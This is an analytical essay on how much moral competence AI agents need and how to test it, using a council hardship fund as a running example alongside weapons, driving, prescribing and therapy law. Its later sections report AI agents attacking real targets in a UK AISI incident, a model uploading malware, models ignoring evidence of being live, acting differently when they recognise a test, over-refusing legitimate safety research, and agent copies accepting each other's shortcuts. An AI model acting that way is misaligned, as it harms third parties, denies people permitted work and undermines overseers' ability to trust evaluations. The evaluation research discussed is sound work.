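The most influential argument for a merely comparative threshold comes from military robotics. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin is convinced that robots can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though he does not believe they will be perfectly ethical. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he accepts the technology on the condition that it outperform soldiers "with respect to noncombatant casualties".

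Arkin supports the comparison with a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Although they reported having had ethics training, 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to.

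He gives six reasons why robots might do better:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Its sensors may eventually be better than a soldier's eyes and ears.
- It can work without fear or anger.
- It need not force new information to fit what it already expects, as people under stress do. Arkin cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
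- It can combine information from more sources, and do so faster.
- It can monitor the soldiers beside it and report their violations, which may discourage them.

If a robot would kill fewer civilians, the army needs a very good reason to send soldiers instead. Arkin's survey figures show that soldiers' conduct could improve, but they provide no evidence that robots would behave better. He calls his laboratory's work on ethical robots very preliminary and lists unsolved problems, including how a robot can tell combatants from noncombatants. His article therefore proposes a threshold without showing that any machine meets it.

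Several of Arkin's reasons do not require autonomy. A remotely controlled robot has no life to protect either, and it can carry the same sensors. An unarmed robot could report soldiers' crimes. Arkin would reply that operators have abused remotely controlled aircraft too, that killing from a distance can numb operators, and that some future battles will be too fast for people to direct. These points may be right, but assessing them requires comparing autonomous weapons with remotely controlled ones, and Arkin's figures are about troops on the ground.

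Soldiers' actual conduct is also a low standard. A civilian is entitled to humane treatment even if most of the marines in her town don't think so, and a robot could mistreat civilians slightly less often than those marines and still do so regularly. Arkin himself wants robots to meet the higher standard of complying with the laws of war, but a threshold based on comparative casualties does not require compliance. It also leaves out some of what those laws protect. A robot might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do and still shoot wounded enemy fighters who are trying to surrender but cannot raise their hands, because it does not recognise the attempt.

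Some critics reject any threshold based on performance. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, presents a dilemma. If autonomous weapons lack capacities very similar to those of humans, they cannot make moral judgements as humans do, and it is unclear who is responsible when they kill people. Zárdai assumes that weapons with those capacities would also be conscious, and argues that creating conscious beings only to send them to war would be cruel.

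The second half of the dilemma is persuasive, but it does not apply to a machine with no experiences. The first half combines two claims. The claim that a machine must judge as humans do depends on whether moral competence needs human understanding. The worry about responsibility would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. Neither claim shows that better performance is worthless, but together they suggest that causing fewer casualties than soldiers do might be necessary but not enough to justify deploying such a weapon.

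### A sum for the hardship fund

Arkin's threshold covers only one kind of harm. The hardship fund has to compare different kinds, and the agent may do better than the caseworkers on one and worse on another. Suppose the fund makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 9,950 are routine and 50 are morally unusual, like the application from the woman who has left her husband. The caseworkers get 4 per cent of the routine cases wrong and mishandle 10 of the unusual ones. The agent gets 2 per cent of the routine cases wrong but mishandles 40 of the unusual ones.

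| | Routine errors | Unusual cases mishandled | Total, all errors equal | Total, unusual failures × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 398 | 10 | 408 | 598 |
| Agent | 199 | 40 | 239 | 999 |

If every error counts the same, the agent is clearly better, with 239 errors against 408. If mishandling an unusual case is 20 times as bad as a routine error, the agent's total is 999 and the caseworkers' is 598. The result depends on the weight, *w*, which is the number of routine errors that are as bad as one unusual failure:

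Caseworkers: 398 + 10*w*

Agent: 199 + 40*w*

The agent makes 199 fewer routine errors and 30 more unusual ones. If each unusual error counts as much as *w* routine errors, the weighted totals are equal when 30*w* = 199, or when *w* is about 6.6. The agent is better only if *w* is below that.

At a weight of 20, the agent could not beat the caseworkers by becoming more accurate only in routine cases. Even if it got every one of them right, its 40 failures in unusual cases would give it a total of 800. With its present routine error rate, it would beat the caseworkers only if it mishandled no more than 19 of the 50 unusual cases. A developer who wanted to improve the agent should therefore work on the unusual cases, but a random test sample of 200 files would contain only one of them on average.

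The number of unusual cases also matters. If there were 10 a year instead of 50, and the failure rates stayed the same, the caseworkers would mishandle two and the agent eight. At a weight of 20, the totals would be about 440 for the caseworkers and 360 for the agent, so the agent would now be better. A machine could therefore be good enough for one council's fund but not for another's that gets more unusual cases.

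The council can't calculate how much more weight to give an unusual error than a routine one, but it could start with what typically happens to people after each. A routine error might make a family wait two weeks for money while they appeal, whereas an unusual one might let a man find out where his wife is living. Few people would say that seven late payments were worse. People who have relied on the fund should help set the weight, because the council saves money if the agent passes and may be tempted to set it low.

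### What the sum omits

Some unusual failures are more serious than others, but a single weight treats them all the same. If the agent mishandles the father's application, his family is cold until someone fixes the mistake. If it overlooks the comment from the man who wrote that none of it will matter after the weekend, he may die. With a weight of 20 for both, 20 late payments would count as much as his death. The council could use several weights, but some failures may be too serious for any number of prompt payments to offset.

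The totals also allow gains for some applicants to cancel wrongs to others. The agent would spare 199 people a routine error, but it would mishandle 80 per cent of the unusual cases, compared with the caseworkers' 20 per cent. Each person in those cases is entitled to a fair hearing, whatever the average error rate. These applicants can therefore demand that the agent meet a minimum standard in unusual cases, however well it handles routine ones.

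Errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose that 500 of the routine applications come from people who write poor English. If the caseworkers' errors are spread evenly, about 20 of those applications go wrong. If all the agent's 199 routine errors are among them, about 40 per cent go wrong. The total number of routine errors has halved, but for this group the risk is ten times as high. The outcome could be even worse if the same agent hears the appeals, since whatever made it misread an application the first time will probably do so again. With twelve caseworkers, the next one might read it differently.

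The council should therefore use the sum only after checking that the agent treats every group acceptably and handles unusual cases about as well as a competent caseworker. This agent would fail the second check whatever weights the sum used.

### Driving

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that the roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, which presents research for the Department for Transport, explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

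The system is only partly in place. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in April that the government would begin issuing permits for self-driving passenger services that spring. The government published its draft safety principles in June and consulted on them until September. It expects the full framework by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

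The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, considered three standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The draft adopts the careful and competent driver as the minimum.

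The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to produce statistically significant results, and the government would have collision figures for a vehicle only after authorising it. It proposes to test how the vehicles behave instead. The agency that runs driving tests has already helped adapt the framework its examiners use so that it can be applied to self-driving vehicles.

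Most of the ten draft principles concern safety and obedience to traffic law, but two go a little further. Vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, a protection that the sum for the hardship fund lacked. They should also be considerate around children, older people and disabled people. A considerate human driver slows down near a child because the child might run out, but a vehicle meets the principle if it slows down reliably, whatever the reason. The law therefore requires safety and acceptable conduct but not moral competence in the fuller sense. It does not require a human in the role either, since authorisation is meant to let vehicles travel without one.

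That seems reasonable for most driving. Traffic law settles much of what a driver should do, and nobody needs a taxi to decide whether their circumstances are exceptional. The case for a higher standard is stronger when a driver also looks after people. A human taxi driver might notice that a passenger is having a stroke, but the draft leaves passengers' wellbeing to other parts of the regulations.

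### Prescribing

American law generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah can agree not to enforce particular rules against a company during a trial, though it has not licensed any machines. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) permits Doctronic's system to authorise prescription renewals. The system must first verify the patient's identity and current prescription, then ask about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. The agreement also suspends certain rules on unprofessional conduct for clinicians whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, but patients keep their right to sue.

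The trial began in January 2026. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for it to stop, because the medicines could have side effects or interact with others. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the state's task is to decide whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". The state let the trial continue.

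In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The doctors thought the system had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would help patients refused unnecessarily, but might let through some who should have seen a doctor. The council would face a similar choice if it adjusted how readily its agent refused. In October, a doctor still had to approve each recommendation, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

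Utah announced three more trials that month. In one, an app from Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for acne to patients who have not had a prescription before. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains. After that they check at least 10 per cent each month. To move to each lighter phase of review, the app must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and must never miss a "hard stop", a patient it should have sent straight to a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

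This rule is better than a single total, which would let thousands of correct prescriptions make up for a missed hard stop. The hardship fund could set a similar rule for applicants in danger. But a rule that the app must never miss a hard stop is a strict test only if the app has many chances to miss one. If two of the first 100 patients need to see a doctor, an app that would miss half of such patients still has a one in four chance of catching both.

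The percentage also depends on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fail a 95 per cent threshold, but its 97 per cent would pass. Both figures measure agreement with doctors, so they would not reveal a mistake that the doctors make too.

Utah therefore requires safety, measured against a licensed professional, and keeps a human in the role until the machine has a track record. It sets no threshold for moral competence as such. August AI's trial comes closest, since its system for renewing prescriptions must also screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Signs of such thoughts are one of the things an experienced caseworker would look for in the comments box, although asking a set question is easier than recognising an unprompted remark.

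### Therapy

Other states have used their professional licensing powers to keep machines from acting as therapists. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Silverboard and Santana (2025), lawyers who summarised the act, attribute it partly to news reports of chatbots giving people inaccurate or harmful recommendations. Nevada adopted a similar measure that year. Five more states passed restrictions in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Maine's law, signed in April, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, and Colorado's ban on therapy chatbots took effect in August.

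These laws require a human in the role, so they set no level of competence for a machine to reach. A chatbot that outperformed every therapist in Maine would still be illegal there. Nebraska's weaker law, described in Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI and forbids it from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care. This protects people from being misled about what they are talking to, but not from bad advice.

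Whether a complete ban is justified depends on the reason for it. If the only reason is that current chatbots give dangerous advice, legislators should be willing to reconsider when a chatbot proves safe. But if the reason is that patients need a therapist who actually cares about them, better advice would not remove the objection.

### Weapons

The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid attacks that would harm civilians excessively relative to the expected military advantage. Deciding what is excessive takes moral as well as technical judgement, and the law assigns that decision to the people who plan and order the attack. An army that gave the decision to a machine would still be responsible for ensuring it was made properly.

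The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, and a person need not approve every shot. The directive also requires extensive testing for safety, but it does not require the weapon itself to be morally competent.

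States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Zárdai wrote in 2023 that campaigners for a ban had won little support from the countries that lead in military technology. A main idea in these talks is "meaningful human control", which would leave at least some decisions to kill to a person. A strict version of that idea would forbid a weapon that chooses its targets without human control, but Arkin's threshold would permit one if it outperformed soldiers.

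### Fitness and character

Human professionals usually have to show good character as well as skill. To become a lawyer in the United States, a person must pass both an examination and a review of character and fitness. In England, a council may license a taxi driver only if it is satisfied that the applicant is a "fit and proper" person, so it may refuse a good driver who has a recent conviction for violence. Medical regulators can stop a skilled doctor from practising for lying to patients.

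These checks don't test moral competence either, since they mostly look for past misconduct, and a person with a clean record may still be thoughtless. Licensing bodies can rely on such crude checks because they assume a great deal about human adults. An examiner doesn't ask a trainee doctor whether she would react if a patient mentioned suicide while asking for a repeat prescription. Almost anyone who has grown up among other people would recognise that the remark matters, and her training builds on that.

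Nobody can make that assumption about a machine. A system might pass the written examination for doctors and still treat the remark as irrelevant to the prescription. The doctors and other experts in Perrone's report want AI prescribers to meet standards like those for humans. They are right about how high the standards should be, but the same examinations would leave out the abilities that examiners take for granted in people, so a machine needs explicit tests of those abilities.

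The checks on character need changing too. A machine has no criminal record, and greed or spite is unlikely to explain its failures. The nearest equivalent to a character check is a review of its record in other jobs, including whether it has misled people or ignored restrictions. That record is less reliable evidence after an update. A doctor's character rarely changes overnight, but a supplier can replace an agent's model that quickly, and every copy may then make a mistake that the old model never made. The council would check a new caseworker's references and review her first decisions before letting her work alone. It should be at least as careful with a new version of the agent, which would take over all the applications at once.

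## Testing a machine's moral judgement and conduct

Once the council has decided how much competence the role demands, it needs evidence that the agent has it. The obvious test is to describe a difficult application and ask the agent what it would do. Language models tend to answer these questions well. UAB Reporter mentions studies in which many people preferred an AI system's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to the *New York Times* ethics columnist's. But an agent could produce a good answer by imitating what people have written about similar cases, and it could act differently when it had a real application to handle and a backlog to clear.

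### Three obstacles

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues propose testing whether a model's answers depend on morally relevant considerations, as well as whether the answers are acceptable. They think showing this dependence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across large numbers of cases, and they describe three obstacles to showing it.

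The most basic problem with these tests is that a language model can imitate good moral reasoning without doing any, because its training text includes the moral problems that researchers usually set, along with commentary on the answers. One symptom is that trivial changes to a question can alter the model's answer. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers could change when they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

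Testing is also difficult because moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A test has to vary both relevant and irrelevant details to find out whether a model can tell them apart.

Moral standards also differ between cultures and areas of life. This is less of a problem for a council that serves one city under written rules than for a company selling a chatbot worldwide, but the council still faces it. The father with the broken boiler spent his August payment on his mother's funeral, and applicants and caseworkers may disagree about how much a family ought to spend on a funeral. Haas and colleagues think a global effort to develop culturally specific tests may be necessary.

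To deal with imitation, they recommend adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar questions designed to expose a model that is only guessing what people want to hear. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Hardly anyone has written about such a family, so a model has no standard answer to repeat and could easily go wrong if it relies on familiar cases with similar wording.

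The council could write its own adversarial cases. Suppose two women apply on the same day, in almost identical words, from the same address, which is a refuge where a support worker helps residents with their forms. The applications look like fraud, and past caseworkers may have refused many like them. A competent agent would consider each woman's circumstances. If the council then changed the case so that both applications named the same bank account, the agent should treat them as possible fraud.

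### What most tests leave out

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. Their counts show that most of these tests bear little resemblance to a caseworker's job.

| What the researchers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
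| Used artificial dilemmas | 37 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdict | 33 |
| Tested whether the model could weigh the morally relevant features | 23 |
| Used cases from real-world sources | 14 |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 |
| Gave the model raw information to search for what mattered | 1 |

The hardship agent would have to do the tasks at the bottom of the table every day. It would receive raw files, and its job would include asking for missing documents. In the case of the woman who has left her husband, the request itself creates the danger.

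Relying on reference answers is also a problem, because reasonable people disagree about many moral cases. Only 10 of the papers assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched the reference. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that researchers also define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same models. A supplier could therefore quote an excellent score from a published test that has almost nothing to do with hardship payments.

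### Finding the facts in an untidy file

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments in 2025 that are closer to the fund's work. In the first, six models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 short moral stories from earlier research. Both models and people listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. For each story, the researchers used each model's first response and the best of four to six human responses. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs.

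To turn these choices into scores, Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired contests:

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^β*i* / (e^β*i* + e^β*j*)

Here β*i* is the score of competitor *i*. The human responses have a score of zero, so a model with a positive score would win more than half of its contests with them. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out the relevant features, so the formula predicts that it would win about 58 per cent of the time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the human responses on this question, and none did significantly worse on any question.

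For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories without morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for picking out relevant features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, equivalent to winning about 41 per cent of contests. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than the human responses, and the other three models were about level with them. No model differed significantly from the humans in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The models that did badly seem to have had trouble picking out the relevant facts, but not reasoning about them afterwards. Professional philosophers, who also took part, did no better than the public.

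Kilov and colleagues attribute the difference to the work an author does when writing a moral story. Someone turning the woman's application into a test question would leave out most of her file, including distracting details, and readers would assume that whatever remained was important. He would use words such as "violent" and "fled", and end by asking whether the agent should request the bank statements. Her actual file might contain a new address, a joint account, three months of supermarket payments and a remark that she would rather not contact her husband, but no explicit sign of a moral problem.

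The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not separate it from other possible causes. The stories in the second experiment were new, whereas the earlier ones may have been in the models' training data. A different group of people judged the responses. Newer models have since replaced all six.

Some of the same researchers have now reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight newer models 1,000 moral stories, then repeated the stories with irrelevant details, unrelated emotional anecdotes or an unrelated chat history added. The study counted a model as undistracted if it listed much the same morally relevant features both times, as measured by software that compares meanings. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content remained similar for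 all eight models.

This method needs no reference answers, so it is easy to repeat, but two similar lists can omit the same feature. A model that overlooks the husband's address in both versions would pass. The researchers also told the models to look for morally relevant features, and nobody will give the hardship agent that instruction each time it opens a file. Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that moral sensitivity to written stories "basically seems solved" on this test. He accepts that the test may not be hard enough to separate good models from better ones, though a very small model failed it. He suggests using records of real agents' work in which something morally relevant is known to have happened. That would be much more useful to the council.

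*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) studied the same kind of anecdotes, with a less reassuring result. The anecdotes could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent even when the right answer was fairly clear, according to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*. The findings are compatible, because a model can list the same considerations as before but weigh them differently. They do not justify concluding that current models generally fail to find moral facts unless someone highlights them. But the council should test what the agent decides, since it could list good considerations and still decide badly.

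### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how language models reason about moral problems in 1,000 scenarios. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for grading the responses, such as whether a response mentions a particular person's interests. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. Another language model checks which criteria each response meets.

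The 14 models in the main comparison were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations against one another. On average they satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about harm but only 47.9 per cent of those about logical reasoning. The largest model in a family was often not the best, and scores barely correlated with results in mathematics or programming. The council therefore can't assume that an agent that is good at other difficult work is also good at moral reasoning.

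*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* disputes the pessimistic interpretation of these scores, pointing out that nobody can say whether 60 per cent is a poor mark without knowing how people would do at the same task. To check its criteria, *MoReBench* had experts write high-quality analyses of 30 scenarios, and two groups of these analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good human answer would also fall well short of full marks.

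The critics also found that 44 per cent of the criteria were more specific than *MoReBench*'s own instructions allowed. They had one language model rewrite these criteria and another review the changes, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The rise supports their complaint about the wording, but the revised test may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, while the far larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. These scores would not help the council choose between the two models, whether because the small one reasons about these cases nearly as well as the large one or because the test fails to measure the difference.

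An answer can also score highly despite a disastrous omission. Suppose the marking scheme for the woman's case has 20 criteria with a weight of 2, and one with a weight of 3 for noticing where the bank will send the statements. An answer that met every criterion except the last would receive 40 of the 43 points, or 93 per cent, even though following it could lead her husband to her.

### Consistency without an answer key

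A council can also test an agent for consistency, which avoids having to agree on the right answer to every case. Libert and colleagues, who found that none of nine leading models followed a coherent policy across three simulated jobs, set four conditions for such a policy:

- **Stability:** Rewording a case does not change the decision.
- **Monotonicity:** As one morally relevant quantity increases, such as the harm at stake, decisions stay the same or move in one direction.
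- **Decisiveness:** Repeated runs of the same case usually end in the same decision.
- **Pareto viability:** The agent does not choose an option when another is permitted and everybody affected prefers it.

One of the jobs involved a confused elderly customer who had earlier turned down an upgrade because of the cost. The model had to decide whether to recommend it again, at prices from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. In another, someone opening an account asked directly how a financial company used personal data, and the model could answer or just link to the privacy policy. The researchers combined five wordings of each scenario with five levels of the quantity at stake and ran each combination 100 times. They also added versions in which one option was clearly better, for a total of 10,500 runs per model.

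Their measure of stability separates the effect of wording from chance. Suppose that the council writes the father's application in five ways, runs each version 100 times, and finds that the agent pays him in 90, 80, 20, 90 and 70 per cent of runs. The average, *p̄*, is 0.7. The variance between the five rates is:

*s*² = Σ(*p̂k* − *p̄*)² / (5 − 1) = 0.34 / 4 = 0.085

Even if the wording had no effect, random differences between runs would produce a variance of about *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/100, or 0.0021. Subtracting this leaves 0.0829, whose square root is about 0.29. The father's choice of words therefore typically moves his chance of payment by about 29 percentage points. A council that looked only at the average would miss this effect.

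Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. An agent that refused every application would be perfectly stable and decisive, which is why Libert and colleagues describe their conditions as a minimum. But an agent whose decisions depend heavily on wording is unfit for the fund under almost any moral theory, so the council can rule it out without settling what "exceptional" means.

*Black Box Deployed* takes a broader approach and proposes ten functional criteria for a system that makes moral decisions:

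- behaviour that agrees with widely accepted moral norms
- sensitivity to context
- fidelity to a set of values
- awareness that people hold different moral views
- resilience under adverse conditions
- trustworthiness
- corrigibility
- partial transparency about its reasoning
- the ability to operate independently within ethical limits
- moral imagination

The paper cautions against strict consistency, since a good decision-maker adjusts to circumstances. The stability test is compatible with this because it changes only the wording. A more serious difficulty is that many of the paper's criteria are, as it acknowledges, hard to measure precisely in open-ended settings. It describes them as aspirational and developmental, and they are more useful to the council as a list of things to look for than as a test with a pass mark. The paper illustrates the criteria with scenarios about an autonomous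 public bus and reports that ChatGPT-4o reasoned well about them, but this is weak evidence that a system would drive a bus well.

### Judging well and acting badly

The bus example raises a problem for nearly every test of moral judgement. Snoswell and colleagues warn that a language model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave accordingly. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. He says his group has so far worked mostly on analytical competence. A person can have either without the other, and may, for example, know exactly what she ought to do and not do it.

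The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, dealt with serious misconduct by AI agents in July 2026. During tests of hacking ability, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. There were 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges, and as far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed, according to the technical report quoted by Willison. The most serious instance involved Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

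The technical report left unclear how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued the attack. The reason matters to anyone designing a test. The model may have missed the morally relevant fact that the people were real, or it may have recognised this and carried on, in which case a better grasp of the facts would not have stopped it.

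A written question about the attack could miss either fault. It would have to mention that the targets were real people, which the model may have overlooked, and a correct answer would not show what the model would do during a task. AISI was testing hacking ability under permissive conditions, so its figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. A hardship agent would also have its safety filters on, and nobody would ask it to attack anything. But the incident is a good reason for the council to test what its agent does in the job, as well as how it answers hypothetical questions.

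Anthropic had to explain several incidents of its own that summer. The one that worried it most involved Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload malicious software to a public repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic identified two recurring faults. The models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task. The company had reported both faults before, but considered these cases more serious.

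A model can carry on with its task by disregarding inconvenient evidence. At the hardship fund, an agent with a target for clearing applications might take the man's comment that none of it will matter after the weekend as a figure of speech, because treating it as serious would delay his application. Most tests of moral judgement state the facts plainly, so they cannot show whether an agent misreads facts that would interfere with its task.

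A machine can also behave badly by being too cautious. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with safety-related research. At the hardship fund, an agent that refused legitimate work would leave people without food.

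Lazar describes a similar fault his group found in how models handle rules. The researchers asked models for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests almost as often as requests that deserved refusal. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, while Grok helped with many it should have refused. An agent that cannot recognise when a rule should be set aside would insist on the woman's bank statements, however well it understood why the evidence rule existed.

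Conduct can also depend on other agents. Libert and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition and pressure may drive AI agents to misbehave. The council might run many copies of its agent at once and have some of them check the others' work.

Suppose one copy starts marking files as fully considered after reading only the first page, and the copies that check its work accept this. Testing a single copy alone could not reveal the problem, so the council should test the whole arrangement it intends to use.

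### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work, so a good result alone does not show that the agent has a good disposition. Lazar expects this problem to complicate his group's plans to test whether models would help people evade clearly unjust orders from illegitimate regimes.

An agent can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. The models in Anthropic's incidents may have been more reckless because they thought they were in a simulation. A test that an agent recognises is therefore unreliable evidence, whether the result is good or bad.

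The council can make its tests harder to recognise by using real files, with their spelling mistakes, badly scanned letters and irrelevant attachments, and by scattering invented cases among them. It can also measure how much recognition affects the agent's decisions by running the same cases twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the decisions differ, the council should disregard any result from a test that the agent could have identified. Reading the agent's notes for remarks about testing will help less, because an agent can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

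### Cases too rare to sample

The fund in the earlier calculation received 50 morally unusual applications a year. Suppose that the council tests the agent on one year's worth and it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were 5.8 per cent, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect result:

(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, the perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. To rule out rates above 1 per cent, the council would need about 300 unusual files, or six years of applications, without a single failure. It could never collect enough files with remarks like the one about the weekend, which might appear a few times a year.

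Invented cases can make up some of the shortage, but they need to differ in what makes them difficult. Rewording one case 300 times does not help, because an agent that understands the case once will probably understand it every time. People can only invent cases they can think of, which is also why the agent needs moral competence in the first place. Experienced caseworkers, domestic abuse advisers and former applicants should therefore write cases separately, because each group will think of things the others miss. The council should also keep some cases back for later versions of the agent. *MoReBench* withholds half of its scenarios from publication so that they do not end up in models' training text.

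Lazar's further reason for caution about rare cases is his group's finding that models' preferences were more coherent on subjects close to their safety training than on subjects further from it. He suspects that the character a model gets from training may not extend far beyond the situations it was trained on, but he has not yet tested this. If he is right, an agent's excellent record in familiar cases would be weakest as evidence of how it would act in the cases that most worry the council.

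### Changes after the test

A test result applies to a particular configuration of the agent. Libert and colleagues found that changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, could alter how often a model violated their conditions by up to 48 percentage points. An engineer might adjust that setting to make the agent's letters less repetitive without realising it could affect who gets paid. The council's approval should therefore cover a specific model with specific instructions, tools and settings, and any change to these should trigger new tests.

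The applications will change too. If applicants learn that mentioning a boiler helps, more of them will mention one, and a pattern that used to be harmless will start to produce bad decisions. A new rule or a sudden rise in rents could bring kinds of application that were not in the test files. The council should add new cases to its tests regularly, even if nobody has changed the agent.

### A test sequence for the hardship agent

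The council should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to lower the standard afterwards. It should also give competent caseworkers the same material so that it can compare the agent with them. The agent's decisions don't affect any applicant in the tests below, which start with the cheapest.

1. **Old files.** The agent decides several hundred closed applications, unedited, including every unusual one the council can find. Experienced caseworkers assess its decisions alongside human ones without knowing which are which. The agent has to match a competent caseworker on unusual files as well as routine ones, and for each group of applicants.
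2. **Altered files.** Staff reword some applications and change a relevant fact in others. The agent's decisions should survive the rewording and respond to the facts.
3. **Unfamiliar cases.** The agent handles new cases, such as the applications from the refuge, mixed in with ordinary files. Staff look for each dangerous omission separately.
4. **A simulated job.** The agent works in a copy of the council's systems for several weeks' worth of applications, with a backlog target and the other agents it would work with. Some of those agents cut corners. Staff record what it pays, refuses and sends, and later ask a fresh copy of the agent whether each questionable action was acceptable.
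5. **A silent trial.** The agent processes live applications while caseworkers continue to make every decision, and none of its letters go out. This exposes it to whatever people are actually writing that month.

If the agent fails one of these tests, the council can usually have it repaired or narrow its duties, then retest it. But one result in the simulated job should stop the deployment. Suppose the agent tells the woman to ask her bank for the missing statements, while a fresh copy, when asked, explains that this could reveal her whereabouts to her husband. The question may have drawn the copy's attention to something the working agent had overlooked, so the council should repeat the run with the danger stated plainly in the file.

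If the agent then stops asking for the statements, it had failed to notice the problem, and better instructions or training might correct that. If it still sends the letter, its judgement is not controlling its conduct, and its good answers in the other tests are no longer evidence of how it will treat applicants. It is then unfit for the job, just as a caseworker would be if they sent that letter knowing where the statements would go.

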